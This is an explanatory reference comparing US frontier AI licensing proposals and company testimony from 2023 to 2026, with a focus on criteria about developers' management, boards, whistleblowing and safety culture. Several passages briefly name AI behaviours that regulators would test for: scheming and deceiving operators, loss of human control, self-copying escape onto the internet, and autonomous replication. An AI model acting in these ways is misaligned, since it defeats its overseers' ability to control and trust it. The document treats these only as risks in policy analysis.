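# What frontier AI licensing proposals say about developers' management, governance and culture

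## What does it mean to license a developer and not only its models?

Frontier AI licensing would require a company to get government permission before it trains or releases the most capable AI models. Since 2023, US senators, AI companies, academics and advocacy groups have proposed versions of it. The decision to grant a license can depend on the model, for instance on whether it could help someone build a weapon. It can also depend on the company, including who runs it, what its board hears about risk, whether staff can report a problem without losing their jobs, and how the company has behaved before. Nuclear and banking regulators already examine applicants this way. The AI proposals differ in how much scrutiny of the company they demand, how precisely they define it, and how much they leave to a future regulator.

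### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The developer is the company or other body that trains the model and decides on its release. Because "highest capability" is hard to apply in court, legislators mostly use training compute instead, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all set the threshold at 10^26 operations, according to Maldonado in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The EU AI Act presumes "systemic risk" from 10^25 operations, but a developer can rebut the presumption by showing its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

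*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and so knows in advance whether the law will apply. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models may fall below a fixed threshold. Many unremarkable models may also end up above it. Grok 3 was the first model to cross 10^26 operations, in February 2025, and Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will be above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

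Some definitions also include a criterion about the company itself. SB 53, for example, reserves its strictest rules for developers with at least $500 million in revenue. But a regulator can't tell from a company's revenue whether it handles danger well.

A licence, or permit, is government permission to do something that would be unlawful without it. Registration is weaker because the developer must give the government information but can go ahead without approval. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, took the weaker approach, requiring companies developing the most powerful systems to report information to the government.

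A safety framework is a developer's own written account of how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. In an independent audit, an outside body examines whether the developer does what a law, or its own framework, requires. A developer that commits to little in its framework can easily pass an audit against it.

### What the licence covers, and what it depends on

A government could license a company, the release of a finished model, or a training run. A company licence would let a developer work on frontier models for as long as it kept to the conditions, and losing it would stop all such work at once. A release licence would cover one finished model, so a refusal would leave the developer free to fix that model or build another. A training permit would be decided before the model exists. The regulator could examine the planned compute, the security of the data centre and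 the tests the developer intends to run, but it would have no test results for the model itself. *Legal Considerations* notes that the capabilities of frontier models are hard to predict before development, and sometimes hard to recognise afterwards. The regulator would therefore have to base its decision largely on the plan and on the people who will carry it out.

A licence for a single model can carry conditions about the company, and a company licence can require every model to pass certain tests. It therefore helps to separate each proposal's organisational criteria, which are conditions about the developer, from its model criteria, which are conditions about a particular model.

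A requirement that the board receive a written safety report before each release is an organisational criterion, which an inspector would check by reading board papers and minutes. A requirement that the model be unable to give meaningful help to someone making a biological weapon is a model criterion, which an inspector would check by testing the model or examining test results. A developer could meet either criterion while failing the other. Its board might diligently read a report showing that a model is dangerous, or it might produce a harmless model even though its directors never asked for a safety report.

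Many real provisions are hard to classify as either organisational or model criteria. A duty to test for bioweapons capability before release concerns the model's abilities, but it is an organisational criterion about procedure because the developer can fulfil it whatever the result. It becomes a model criterion only if a bad result blocks the release. Some scholars argue that the law should focus entirely on companies because models change so quickly.

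### How nuclear and financial regulators assess an applicant

In the US, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, assesses the applicant as well as the plant. The *License applications* section of the Atomic Energy Act requires applicants to provide the information the NRC needs to judge their "technical and financial qualifications" and their character, along with technical specifications for the facility. A neighbouring section prohibits transferring a licence, even indirectly by transferring control, without the NRC's written consent.

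The regulation that guides the NRC's decisions on reactor licences, *Common standards*, makes the same division. The processes, equipment and operating procedures must together give reasonable assurance that the applicant will comply with the rules and that the public will be safe. Separately, the applicant must be technically and financially qualified for the work it proposes. Electric utilities that apply to operate a commercial reactor are exempt from the financial requirement. In September 2026 the NRC proposed aligning the financial requirements with Part 53, a newer set of reactor rules, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026).

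Those headings would mean little without the kind of detail that nuclear licensing requires. Under Part 53, as published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, applicants describe their organisational structure, the allocation of responsibilities and authorities, and the qualifications they require of operating personnel. Applicants for an operating licence must also describe the "managerial and administrative controls" that will keep operation safe, according to CustomsMobile's copy of *Appendix B to Part 50*, the federal quality assurance criteria. The NRC also licenses control-room operators individually. An AI equivalent would have a developer submit an organisation chart, job requirements and a management plan with its model evaluations.

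British financial regulation puts more weight on the people who run a firm. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a firm needs authorisation to take deposits or carry on other regulated business, and it must meet a set of "threshold conditions" to get and keep that authorisation. The suitability condition requires the firm to be fit and proper. The regulator considers, among other things, whether the managers have adequate skills and experience and act with probity, and whether the firm is likely to conduct its affairs soundly and prudently. Other conditions concern the firm's resources, its business model and whether a regulator could supervise it effectively.

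A firm's authorisation does not cover its executives, so the firm normally also needs the regulator's approval before someone takes up a designated senior management function, such as chief executive. The application includes a statement of the candidate's responsibilities, and the regulator must be satisfied that the candidate is fit and proper. If a bank later gets into trouble, that statement shows who was responsible for the matter. If frontier AI were regulated in the same way, a developer would have to name the executive who answers for safety, and the regulator could reject that person.

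### Safety culture

Skills, money and job descriptions don't cover how people behave when safety conflicts with other goals, a factor that accident investigators keep finding. The nuclear industry calls this safety culture. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident, but did not define it until the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), usually known as INSAG-4. That report defines it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes" in organisations and individuals which ensures that nuclear safety issues get the attention their significance warrants, "as an overriding priority". In a follow-up report, the IAEA (1998) described the definition as widely known. A later version, reproduced in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), drops the reference to nuclear plants and covers protection and safety generally.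 For AI developers, the term can mean the shared values and habits that determine how much weight people give to safety in practice.

The 1991 group held that culture is a matter of structure as well as attitude. Its report covers reporting lines, staffing and pay, including the principle that incentives at a plant should not be based on production levels alone. But the group also held that good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically. It recognised that this makes an organisation hard to assess, since every manager who reads such a description is likely to reply "But this is what we do already". It therefore looked for visible signs of people's attitudes, such as whether staff follow procedures when a quicker method is available, whether they stop and think when something unforeseen happens, how thorough the reviews are after an incident, and how quickly corrections follow.

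The NRC adopted the idea of safety culture without making it a condition of a licence. Its *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) describes nine traits of a positive safety culture, including leaders who show commitment to safety in their decisions, a questioning attitude, and an environment in which staff can raise concerns without fear of retaliation. The statement covers applicants as well as existing licensees, but it is unenforceable because, as the NRC explained, a policy statement does not bind licensees. The NRC also said that it had not developed the traits for use in inspections and that it "will not monitor or trend values", which it left to the organisations themselves. It would continue to monitor performance, which might indicate problems in an organisation's culture.

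The NRC does consider safety culture when it supervises operating reactors. After serious damage was found in the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the agency revised its oversight process so that inspectors could better detect weak safety culture (NRC, *Safety Culture Policy Statement* page). Inspectors link their findings to "cross-cutting" areas, such as human performance, that affect many kinds of work. In January 2026 the commission decided that inspectors should record these links at a broader level than before (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). In a published vote sheet, one commissioner called the programme too subjective but acknowledged that abolishing it would remove the only part of reactor oversight that captures insights into safety culture. The commissioner wanted staff to look for objective measures. Fifteen years after the policy statement, the agency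 was still arguing over how to measure culture at plants its inspectors visit routinely. An AI bill that made culture a test for getting a licence would do something the NRC has avoided.

### A procedure, a reporting line and a culture

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires a bioweapons test before every release. An auditor can verify the procedure fairly easily by reading the framework and checking the test records against the list of released models. The result is close to a yes or no.

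Suppose the framework also requires the company to send the results to a safety committee of the board. A company can run every test on schedule and still fail to report the results properly, and an organisation chart proves little about how reporting works in practice. The auditor needs to trace a particular result from the testers to the directors and check whether it arrived in time, whether anyone softened it on the way, and whether the committee had the power to delay the release.

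A developer's culture shows in how its staff respond when a safety test gives an ambiguous result two days before a launch. Someone has to decide whether to repeat the test, and a junior employee may have to tell a senior colleague that the launch should wait. No document can settle in advance how that conversation goes, so an auditor can only gather indirect evidence, such as past launches delayed for safety reasons, private interviews with testers, and what happened to the careers of people who objected. This evidence takes longer to collect, and two competent auditors might interpret it differently.

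In a draft for the IAEA, Edgar Schein (2014), a scholar of organisational culture, described how hospitals had tried persuasion and rules to make doctors wash their hands, but the rate was still too low. Then someone sincerely asked a group of doctors why they did not do it. They talked about inconvenience and lost time, and hospitals installed easy-to-reach dispensers. An audit of the written rule would have found nothing wrong. Schein's general advice, quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, was to look for conflicts between an organisation's stated values and its observable behaviour, and then to find out what drives the behaviour.

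### A six-point checklist

The licensing proposals use different terms and range from short outlines to full bills, so this reference compares them all against the list below. The list was made for this reference, and no legislature or regulator has adopted it. Each point does have a counterpart in the 1991 nuclear report.

| Point | Evidence that would satisfy it | Counterpart in the IAEA report |
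|---|---|---|
| Responsible people | Named, qualified individuals with written duties and the authority to stop a training run or release | Documented duties without gaps or overlaps |
| Board and reporting lines | Minutes showing that safety findings reached directors before a decision, and what they did about them | Safety as an important item at board meetings |
| Risk programme and resources | A safety framework in actual use, with the staff, money and computing power to carry it out | Enough experienced staff to work without undue haste |
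| Internal checks | Reports by a unit independent of the development team, with management's responses | Internal surveillance units that report to senior management |
| Speaking up and incident learning | A protected channel that staff know and use, and incident reviews that led to changes | Staff who report their own errors, and sanctions that do not encourage concealment |
| Record and culture | Past compliance with laws and promises, staff interviews, and decisions in which safety competed with schedule | The plant's safety experience and conversations with staff at all levels |

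On each point, a proposal may be specific enough that a developer could read it and know what to do. It may leave the matter to a regulator, for example by requiring "adequate" governance and telling an agency to define it. Or it may not address the point at all, which a reader can confirm only by searching the whole text, because press releases and summaries omit a great deal.

Some rows are easier to satisfy on paper than others. A developer can appoint a responsible executive quickly, but a record takes years to build, and a new company has none. The six points measure only what a proposal requires, and a proposal that covers all of them would not necessarily make developers safer. The 1991 group offered its own list of questions as an aid to self-examination and warned against using it as a yes-or-no checklist.

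## What did the Blumenthal–Hawley framework ask of companies?

In September 2023 US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act. The one-page document outlined what Congress should enact but was not itself a bill. Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on technology, and Hawley was its senior Republican. The framework, available from Blumenthal's office, has five headings that cover, in order, licensing, legal liability, exports to rival countries, transparency, and protection for consumers and children.

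### The licensing clause

The clause covers companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" (the framework's example is GPT-4) or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. This includes far more than frontier developers, and the senators gave no compute threshold or other test for "sophisticated".

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework would require the companies it covers to "register" with an independent oversight body. It also sets out "licensing requirements", which include registering information about models and are conditional on the developer maintaining programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting. Registration and licensing are different regimes, and the heading and the conditions suggest that the framework means a real licence. But it does not specify which activity would require one, which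 could be training a model, releasing it, or working on the covered models at all.

All four programmes are organisational criteria, because each is something a company runs. Risk management and incident reporting concern the organisation most directly. A company can't manage risk without deciding who looks for dangers and who acts on them, and it can't report incidents unless staff notice them and pass them on. Testing and data governance are also company procedures, but they concern the model and its training data. The clause doesn't make the licence depend on a test result, so if a model turned out to help people build weapons, the regulator would have to rely on the words "risk management" to refuse a licence.

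The word "maintaining" makes the condition an ongoing one. A test result may not hold for the developer's next model, or even for an updated version of the same one. If a developer got its licence in January with a testing team of twenty and disbanded the team in June, the January results would still stand, but the developer would no longer meet the condition because it would no longer be maintaining a testing programme. In principle, a regulator could then step in before the company had built anything dangerous.

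But the framework gives the regulator no clear way to do that. It does not mention suspending or revoking a licence, or say how long a licence lasts. The oversight body can audit "companies seeking licenses", which covers applicants but may not cover companies that already have a licence.

The senators also set no standard for an adequate risk management programme, so a two-page policy and a department of fifty people could both qualify. Until Congress or the oversight body wrote a standard, auditors would have the power to examine a company but nothing to measure it against.

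The clause ends by requiring "strong conflict of interest rules" for "personnel", meaning the oversight body's staff, not employees of AI companies. The requirement follows a sentence about the body's own duties, and its stated purpose is to prevent capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, and the revolving door, in which officials move between the regulator and the industry. The framework would not forbid a developer's head of safety from holding a large amount of company stock while deciding whether to release a model.

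### The framework against the six-point checklist

| Point | What the framework contains |
|---|---|
| Responsible people | Nothing |
| Board and reporting lines | Nothing |
| Risk programme and resources | Programmes for risk management, testing and data governance, with no standard for any of them and nothing on staff or money |
| Internal checks | Nothing inside the company, though the oversight body may audit applicants |
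| Speaking up and incident learning | A programme for reporting adverse incidents and a public database that includes significant ones, but no protection for staff who raise concerns and no duty to learn from incidents |
| Record and culture | Nothing |

The one-page framework leaves out boards, though that doesn't mean the senators decided boards don't matter. Lack of space is only part of the explanation, because the framework does cover watermarks on deepfakes, a role for state attorneys general and conflict-of-interest rules for the regulator's staff.

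The gap in the fifth row matters in practice because a reporting programme covers events that have already happened. If an engineer warns that a model is unsafe and a manager overrules the warning, there may be no incident to report until the model causes harm. The framework would record that harm in a public database, but it would not protect the engineer or require anyone to answer the warning.

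### Where the licensing idea came from

The subcommittee held three hearings on AI between May and September 2023. At the first, on 16 May, Hawley wondered whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb, according to the official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024). In his opening statement, Blumenthal called for testing, disclosure of known risks and access for independent researchers, but not for licences.

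Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, pressed the witnesses on licensing. He pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He wanted an AI agency that "issues them a license and can take it away", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. The law firm Pillsbury listed Graham, Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the senators at the hearing who supported a federal AI agency.

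By the second hearing, on 25 July, Blumenthal had put a licensing regime first among his "core standards". His remarks, published by his office as *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, also called for testing and auditing by objective third parties or, preferably, by the new agency. Under the framework, which followed six weeks later, the oversight body would do the auditing, as he preferred, and private auditors would have no role.

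Blumenthal made his own comparisons with other regulated industries at the third hearing, on 12 September (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2025). He told colleagues who thought existing law was enough that rules on airline and drug safety had not removed the need for specific rules on medical devices and cars. He said a new body could adapt rules from the aviation, drug, trade and consumer product regulators. He also recalled that after the Boeing 737 MAX crashed, airlines around the world had looked to the United States to approve the redesigned plane.

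Most of these comparisons were about product safety. Graham's was different because the NRC examines the applicant's competence as well as the plant. But he used it to argue that companies should need permission and fear losing it, and did not discuss what the NRC asks applicants about their management.

The same hearing showed how much the framework had left open. Blumenthal described a licensing regime for companies. Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, asked whether the licence would be for training a model, selling access to it or deploying it, and "Who is the licensed entity?" Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought it should mostly be a licence to deploy. A deployment licence would shift attention from the company's continuing programmes to the state of one finished model. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, warned that industry turns audits and assessments into box-checking. That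 is a particular danger when the law names a programme but sets no standard for it. Blumenthal said that he and Hawley had "no pride of authorship" and hoped to have legislation by the end of the year.

### What two policy groups found missing

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, responded that lawmakers could not properly license AI firms until they had defined safety, responsibility and the harms they wanted firms to prevent. The lack of these definitions is the weakness in the four programmes, because nobody can judge a company's risk management without knowing which risks it should manage. CSET offered its work on the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of harms involving AI, as a starting point. A shared catalogue would help most with incident reporting, because companies and the regulator would then count the same kinds of events.

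The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group worried about catastrophic risks, urged Congress to pass the framework. In *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), the group asked for specific criteria for deciding which systems need a licence. The oversight body would adjust the criteria as developers learned to get more capability from the same amount of computing. Models that clearly posed no catastrophic risk, such as those for forecasting demand, would get a fast-track exemption.

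The group also said the licensing body should examine three subjects: engineering safeguards and their limits, information security, and dangerous capabilities such as bioweapon design, strategic deception and autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself without human help. Only information security is mainly about how the company behaves, including what it plans to share and how it keeps intruders out. The group described the four programmes as requirements "for AI systems to receive a license", although the framework places them on developers.

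Neither response mentions boards, responsible executives or protection for staff who speak up. The Center for AI Policy relied more on liability to influence companies' conduct. It proposed that a developer whose model caused more than $100 million in tangible damage should have to pay even without proof of negligence. That risk might well make directors ask about safety, but it leaves them to decide how to organise safety work.

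### The Graham–Warren platform licence

Graham had already proposed licensing in a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023*, which he and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced in July, six weeks before the framework appeared. It would create a commission to regulate large digital platforms, with an office to license the dominant ones. Lenhart (2023), in *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency For AI and Other Digital Things*, thought that the bill's definition of a platform would probably cover generative AI tools. But the licensing requirement is based on a platform's size rather than the danger of its technology, so a small developer with a dangerous model would not need a licence.

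The bill's licensing title sets no test of competence or character. The office "shall grant" a licence to every operator of a platform that the commission designates as dominant. The main exception is that the office must refuse a foreign applicant if the government's foreign investment committee finds a threat to national security.

Losing the licence is much harder. When the office petitions for revocation, the commission must consider two matters:

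- whether the operator has engaged in "repeated, egregious, and illegal misconduct" that caused significant harm to its users, employees, shareholders or business partners, or to communities where it does business
- whether it has failed to deal with the causes, for example by dismissing the executives who oversaw the misconduct

According to a one-page summary from Senator Graham's office, platforms would risk losing their licence if they repeatedly broke the law. That is a lower bar than the bill's, under which repeated violations would be a weak case for revoking a licence if they were minor or if the company had already removed the people responsible.

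The process is also slow. The operator has up to 180 days to respond, the commission has up to 180 more to rule, and the revocation takes effect a year after that, or later if the operator goes to court. If both use all their time, the operator keeps its licence for about two years after the petition. It then loses its legal status as a corporation under federal law and may not operate in the United States. A commission might hesitate to impose such a severe penalty on an operator with hundreds of millions of users.

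The bill is most specific about who is responsible, a subject the framework does not address. Every year the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the chief information security officer must jointly certify that the company complies with the bill's rules on transparency, competition, privacy and national security. An officer who knowingly lies in the certificate faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $10 million, or both. The commission may also make rules to ensure that these officers have the resources to check that the certificate is true.

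The Graham–Warren bill also restricts directors by nationality. An operator that is not American must own an American subsidiary, whose board may include only a limited number of non-citizens and nobody from a foreign adversary. Graham and Warren wrote the bill for companies like Google, Facebook and Amazon, so these rules are not a safety regime for frontier models. But they do show that senators in 2023 were willing to make named executives answer personally for a company's compliance.

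### The 2025 bill

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025. Unlike their earlier framework, it is a full bill, and it defines its scope far more precisely. It applies to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Secretary of Energy can change that definition only if Congress approves.

A developer must take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and give the Secretary the materials needed for it, which may include code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Nobody may deploy a covered system without complying. The fine is at least $1 million a day, and it applies to a developer that refuses to take part even if it has released nothing.

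Under the bill, the department would test models for dangers such as loss of human control, weaponisation and scheming, in which a system deceives the people running it, and give the developer a formal report. A developer that cooperated fully could deploy the model even if the report was alarming, because the bill bans deployment only for failure to cooperate and sets no safety criteria. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* incorrectly reported that a model would have to meet required safety criteria before deployment. MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* was closer to the bill's text in reporting that developers could not deploy new models until they complied with the bill's requirements.

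None of the four company programmes from 2023 survived:

- **Risk management:** The department would recommend ways to contain and reduce the risks it found, but the developer would have no duty to adopt them.
- **Pre-deployment testing:** The government would do the testing, and a developer with no testing team of its own could comply.
- **Data governance:** The Secretary could demand the training data, but the bill has no rules on how a company collects or manages it.
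- **Adverse incident reporting:** The bill defines an "adverse AI incident" at length, but uses the term only to describe what the government's tests should estimate the likelihood of. Companies would not have to report incidents.

The bill also drops the power to audit applicants and contains nothing about a developer's directors, executives, whistleblowers or culture. The closest provision requires developers to supply information "necessary to carry out the program". The listed examples all concern the AI system, but the list is not exhaustive, so a determined Secretary might argue that a proper evaluation also needs records of how the company made its safety decisions.

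Hawley's stated aim helps explain the change. In a statement that Nextgov quoted, he said he wanted Congress and the public to be "better informed about potential risks". A government needs access to models to learn what they can do, but it can wait to address how the company is managed.

The bill mentions licensing only as part of a plan for permanent oversight, which the Secretary would have to send Congress within 360 days of enactment and update every year. The plan would include recommended "licensing requirements" based on the test data. Tests of models would produce little evidence about boards or reporting lines, so a plan based on them would probably concentrate on models too. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, still listed it as not enacted in a February 2026 copy of its entry, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act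 of 2025*.

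## What did AI companies tell lawmakers a licence should require?

While senators were working out their licensing proposals in 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft told them that the most advanced AI models should need a licence. Their witnesses talked mostly about tests and safeguards for models. Only IBM, which did not want a new agency, named jobs that a developer should create. By 2026 OpenAI was no longer asking for licensing and instead wanted outside auditors to examine developers' governance every year.

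### Altman's plan for an agency

Sam Altman opened his testimony on 16 May 2023 by suggesting that the government combine licensing and testing requirements for both developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities, according to a rush transcript (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

Later in the hearing Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Altman's answer, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, had three parts:

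- A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away.
- Safety standards would set specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, for example to show that it cannot copy itself and escape onto the internet.
- Independent experts, from neither the company nor the agency, would audit whether the model met the standards.

The tests and audits in this answer are criteria for the model, not the company. Altman's auditors would check a model's performance on particular questions, so they could approve a model from a company that had no safety staff and had paid a contractor to run the tests. The power to revoke a licence would give the agency leverage over the company, but Altman did not name any management failure that would justify revoking one.

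Altman also wanted the need for a licence to depend on the model. When Jon Ossoff asked how a law should define its scope, Altman said that a compute threshold would be easiest but that he would prefer a list of capabilities. His examples were the ability to manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents. He told Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, that he wanted licensing for the much more powerful systems still to come, not for models with the capabilities of 2023.

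Hawley asked whether developers should pause for six months. Altman replied that audits, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and safety standards "that a model needs to pass before training" mattered more than a pause. But a model can't pass a test before it is trained, so the pre-training standards would need criteria for the developer's organisation, which Altman did not offer in that exchange.

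Altman told the senators that a nonprofit governed OpenAI, that its charter committed it to safety, and that he held no equity in the company. He offered these facts as reasons to trust OpenAI and did not ask Congress to require anything similar of other developers. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside him, accepted Altman's sincerity but pointed out that other people can buy a company like OpenAI "and do what they like". Nuclear law deals with this problem by requiring the regulator's consent before anyone transfers control of a licence.

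### OpenAI's comment to the telecommunications agency

Four weeks later, OpenAI responded to a request from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, for views on how to hold AI developers accountable. OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) supported both registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable models. Developers might have to disclose large training runs to the government. They might also need a licence to create models "likely to prove more capable than models previously shown to be safe". The cloud companies that supply the computing power might need licences too, which would give the government a second way to enforce the rules.

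OpenAI suggested that a licence could require developers to assess risks before deployment and adopt state-of-the-art safeguards for security and deployment. Risk assessment is an organisational criterion, but OpenAI did not say who should do the assessment, who should read it, or what result should stop a release. It added that many of the other practices NTIA was considering could also become licence requirements.

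OpenAI cited air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking to show that licensing is normal in dangerous industries. But it did not propose the scrutiny of managers that comes with a licence in nuclear power and banking.

The comment does mention governance in a separate passage on independent assessment, where OpenAI wrote that an outside assessor might look at a particular deployment, a model, or "organizational governance and risk management practices". OpenAI also distinguished between a team that checks its own work and a separate team in the same company that tests the model independently. These ideas would be useful for an organisational criterion, but OpenAI presented them as options, not as conditions of a licence. OpenAI, which chose its own outside testers at the time, said that the choice of assessors and the expectations they should apply needed more work.

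### Microsoft and Nvidia

Microsoft published a blueprint for governing AI in May 2023. Its president, Brad Smith, testified at the hearing on 12 September, just after Blumenthal and Hawley released their framework. Smith called the framework a strong step, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. In his opening statement he asked for licences for advanced models and for using AI in high-risk situations. An independent agency would oversee them, with controls like those in the voluntary commitments companies made at the White House that July. He also wanted separate levels of obligation for companies that develop AI and companies that deploy it, and noted that Microsoft does both.

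Smith's most concrete condition was a "safety brake" for any AI system that controls critical infrastructure, such as an electrical grid or a water supply. He compared it to the circuit breaker in a house. This condition applies to the system, and an engineer can check whether the brake works. But a household circuit breaker trips automatically. If a person has to stop the AI system, the brake's effectiveness depends on the organisation, because an operator who expects to be punished for a false alarm may wait too long.

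Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, took a narrower view of licensing. Its chief scientist, William Dally, said that AI services in high-risk sectors could face stricter licensing and certification, with lighter rules elsewhere. He dismissed the idea of an uncontrollable general AI as science fiction. Under this approach, a hospital's diagnostic service might need a licence while the developer of the underlying model did not, so licensing would not involve examining how the developer was run.

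### IBM's ethics official and ethics board

Montgomery (2023), in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, asked Congress for "precision regulation", or rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. She compared AI to a wrench, which can be used to assemble a desk or an aeroplane, products whose rules depend on their use. Under her proposal, companies with high-risk uses would have to assess the effects on the public, test for bias, and attest that they had done so.

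When Lindsey Graham asked whether the United States needed an AI agency, Montgomery answered "I don't think so". But when asked whether companies should need licences to produce AI tools, she said that some of them potentially should. She later agreed with Cory Booker that she could imagine a need for a specialised agency to monitor AI.

Her written testimony is more specific about a company's internal organisation than OpenAI's comment. Companies that develop or use AI, she wrote, "must have (or be required to have)" strong internal governance. She gave two examples:

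- a lead AI ethics official, responsible for the organisation's strategy for trustworthy AI
- an AI ethics board or similar body, which would be a central source of help in carrying out that strategy

IBM already had both, and Montgomery co-chaired the board. She wrote that the board reviewed uses of the technology, trained staff and worked with a network of contacts across the company. She also wrote that it played a central part in IBM's decision to stop selling general-purpose facial recognition. Montgomery had a stake in the board's reputation, but she was describing an internal body that influenced a commercial decision, which is what an organisational criterion should achieve.

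The proposal itself would require less. An ethics board of this kind is an internal committee, separate from the company's board of directors, and Montgomery did not propose that it report to the directors or be able to stop a release. A developer could have both of the things she listed by appointing an ethics official with no staff and a committee that met twice a year.

It is also unclear whether IBM wanted Congress to make these roles compulsory. The written testimony includes the words "or be required to have", but Montgomery left them out when she spoke, according to Hendrix's transcript. Three weeks later, in *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, Montgomery (2023) answered Senator Durbin's request for the specific regulations IBM supported. Her list included impact assessments, disclosure to consumers, federal law that overrides similar state laws, and enforcement by expert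 agencies instead of private lawsuits. It did not include an ethics official or an ethics board. IBM was therefore clearer than OpenAI about what a well-governed company should have, but no clearer about whether the law should require it.

Montgomery did write about a licence in another sense. She said that society grants IBM its "license to operate" and that customers will leave a company that behaves irresponsibly. The risk of losing customers may protect a business client who can question IBM before signing a contract, but it would do little for people harmed by a frontier model they had never bought or used.

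### The 2025 hearing

When Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, he no longer argued for a licensing agency. His written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman, Co-Founder and CEO, OpenAI* (2025), proposes no licence, no pre-release approval and no rules for a developer's management. On safety, he wrote that OpenAI red-teams "relentlessly" and leads the industry in transparency. He gave much more space to infrastructure, including Stargate, a $500 billion investment project.

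The hearing was about competition with other countries, so witnesses had less reason to dwell on regulation than in 2023. Even so, Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* describes Altman, Smith and two other executives urging lawmakers to take a hands-off approach, and calls this a notable shift for some of them. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, brought up OpenAI's own organisation, asking Altman about changes to its structure and whether it would honour its charter (Office of Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, 2025, *Senator Blunt Rochester Questions OpenAI CEO Sam Altman During Commerce Hearing*).

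### OpenAI's 2026 proposals

A year later, OpenAI again proposed federal oversight, but without a licence. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, called for the government to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, would test the models and could recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would make that decision, then publish the findings and its response, so CAISI could put pressure on it only through bad publicity. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. CAISI would have much less power than the agency Altman proposed in 2023, which could have put a developer out of business.

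The 2026 blueprint, however, asks much more of the company. Large frontier developers would hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they were complying with the safety requirements. The audit would cover the developer's internal controls, its governance structures and how it put its safety framework into practice. Separately, organisations certified by CAISI would carry out periodic technical assessments, covering models that a developer uses only internally, how it monitors them, and how far AI is speeding up AI development.

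OpenAI also asked for whistleblower protection, which the Blumenthal–Hawley framework lacked. Its proposal would bar companies from retaliating against employees who report credible concerns about severe risks, safety failures or violations of the law to company leaders, regulators or other authorities. For example, an engineer whose manager overruled a warning could take it to a regulator before any accident happened.

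The table sets OpenAI's two papers and IBM's testimony against the six-point checklist.

| Point | OpenAI's 2023 comment | Montgomery's 2023 testimony for IBM | OpenAI's 2026 blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible people | Nothing | A lead AI ethics official | Nothing |
| Board and reporting lines | Governance as a possible subject for outside assessors | An internal ethics board, with nothing on directors | A yearly audit that covers governance structures, with no account of what they should be |
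| Risk programme and resources | Risk assessment and state-of-the-art safeguards, with nothing on staff or money | Strong governance processes, and impact assessments for high-risk uses | A published safety framework, evaluations of severe risks, and security for model weights |
| Internal checks | Independent internal testing as an option | An ethics board, which at IBM reviews uses of AI | A yearly audit of internal controls |
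| Speaking up and incident learning | Nothing | Nothing | Protection from retaliation, and a duty to report critical safety incidents |
| Record and culture | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

OpenAI asked for more organisational duties after it stopped asking for a licence. The 2026 plan still has no counterpart to IBM's ethics official, so an auditor might find that a company had broken its own safety framework but that nobody had the job of preventing it. The entry on governance structures is similarly weak because it depends on common audit standards that OpenAI wanted but did not set out.

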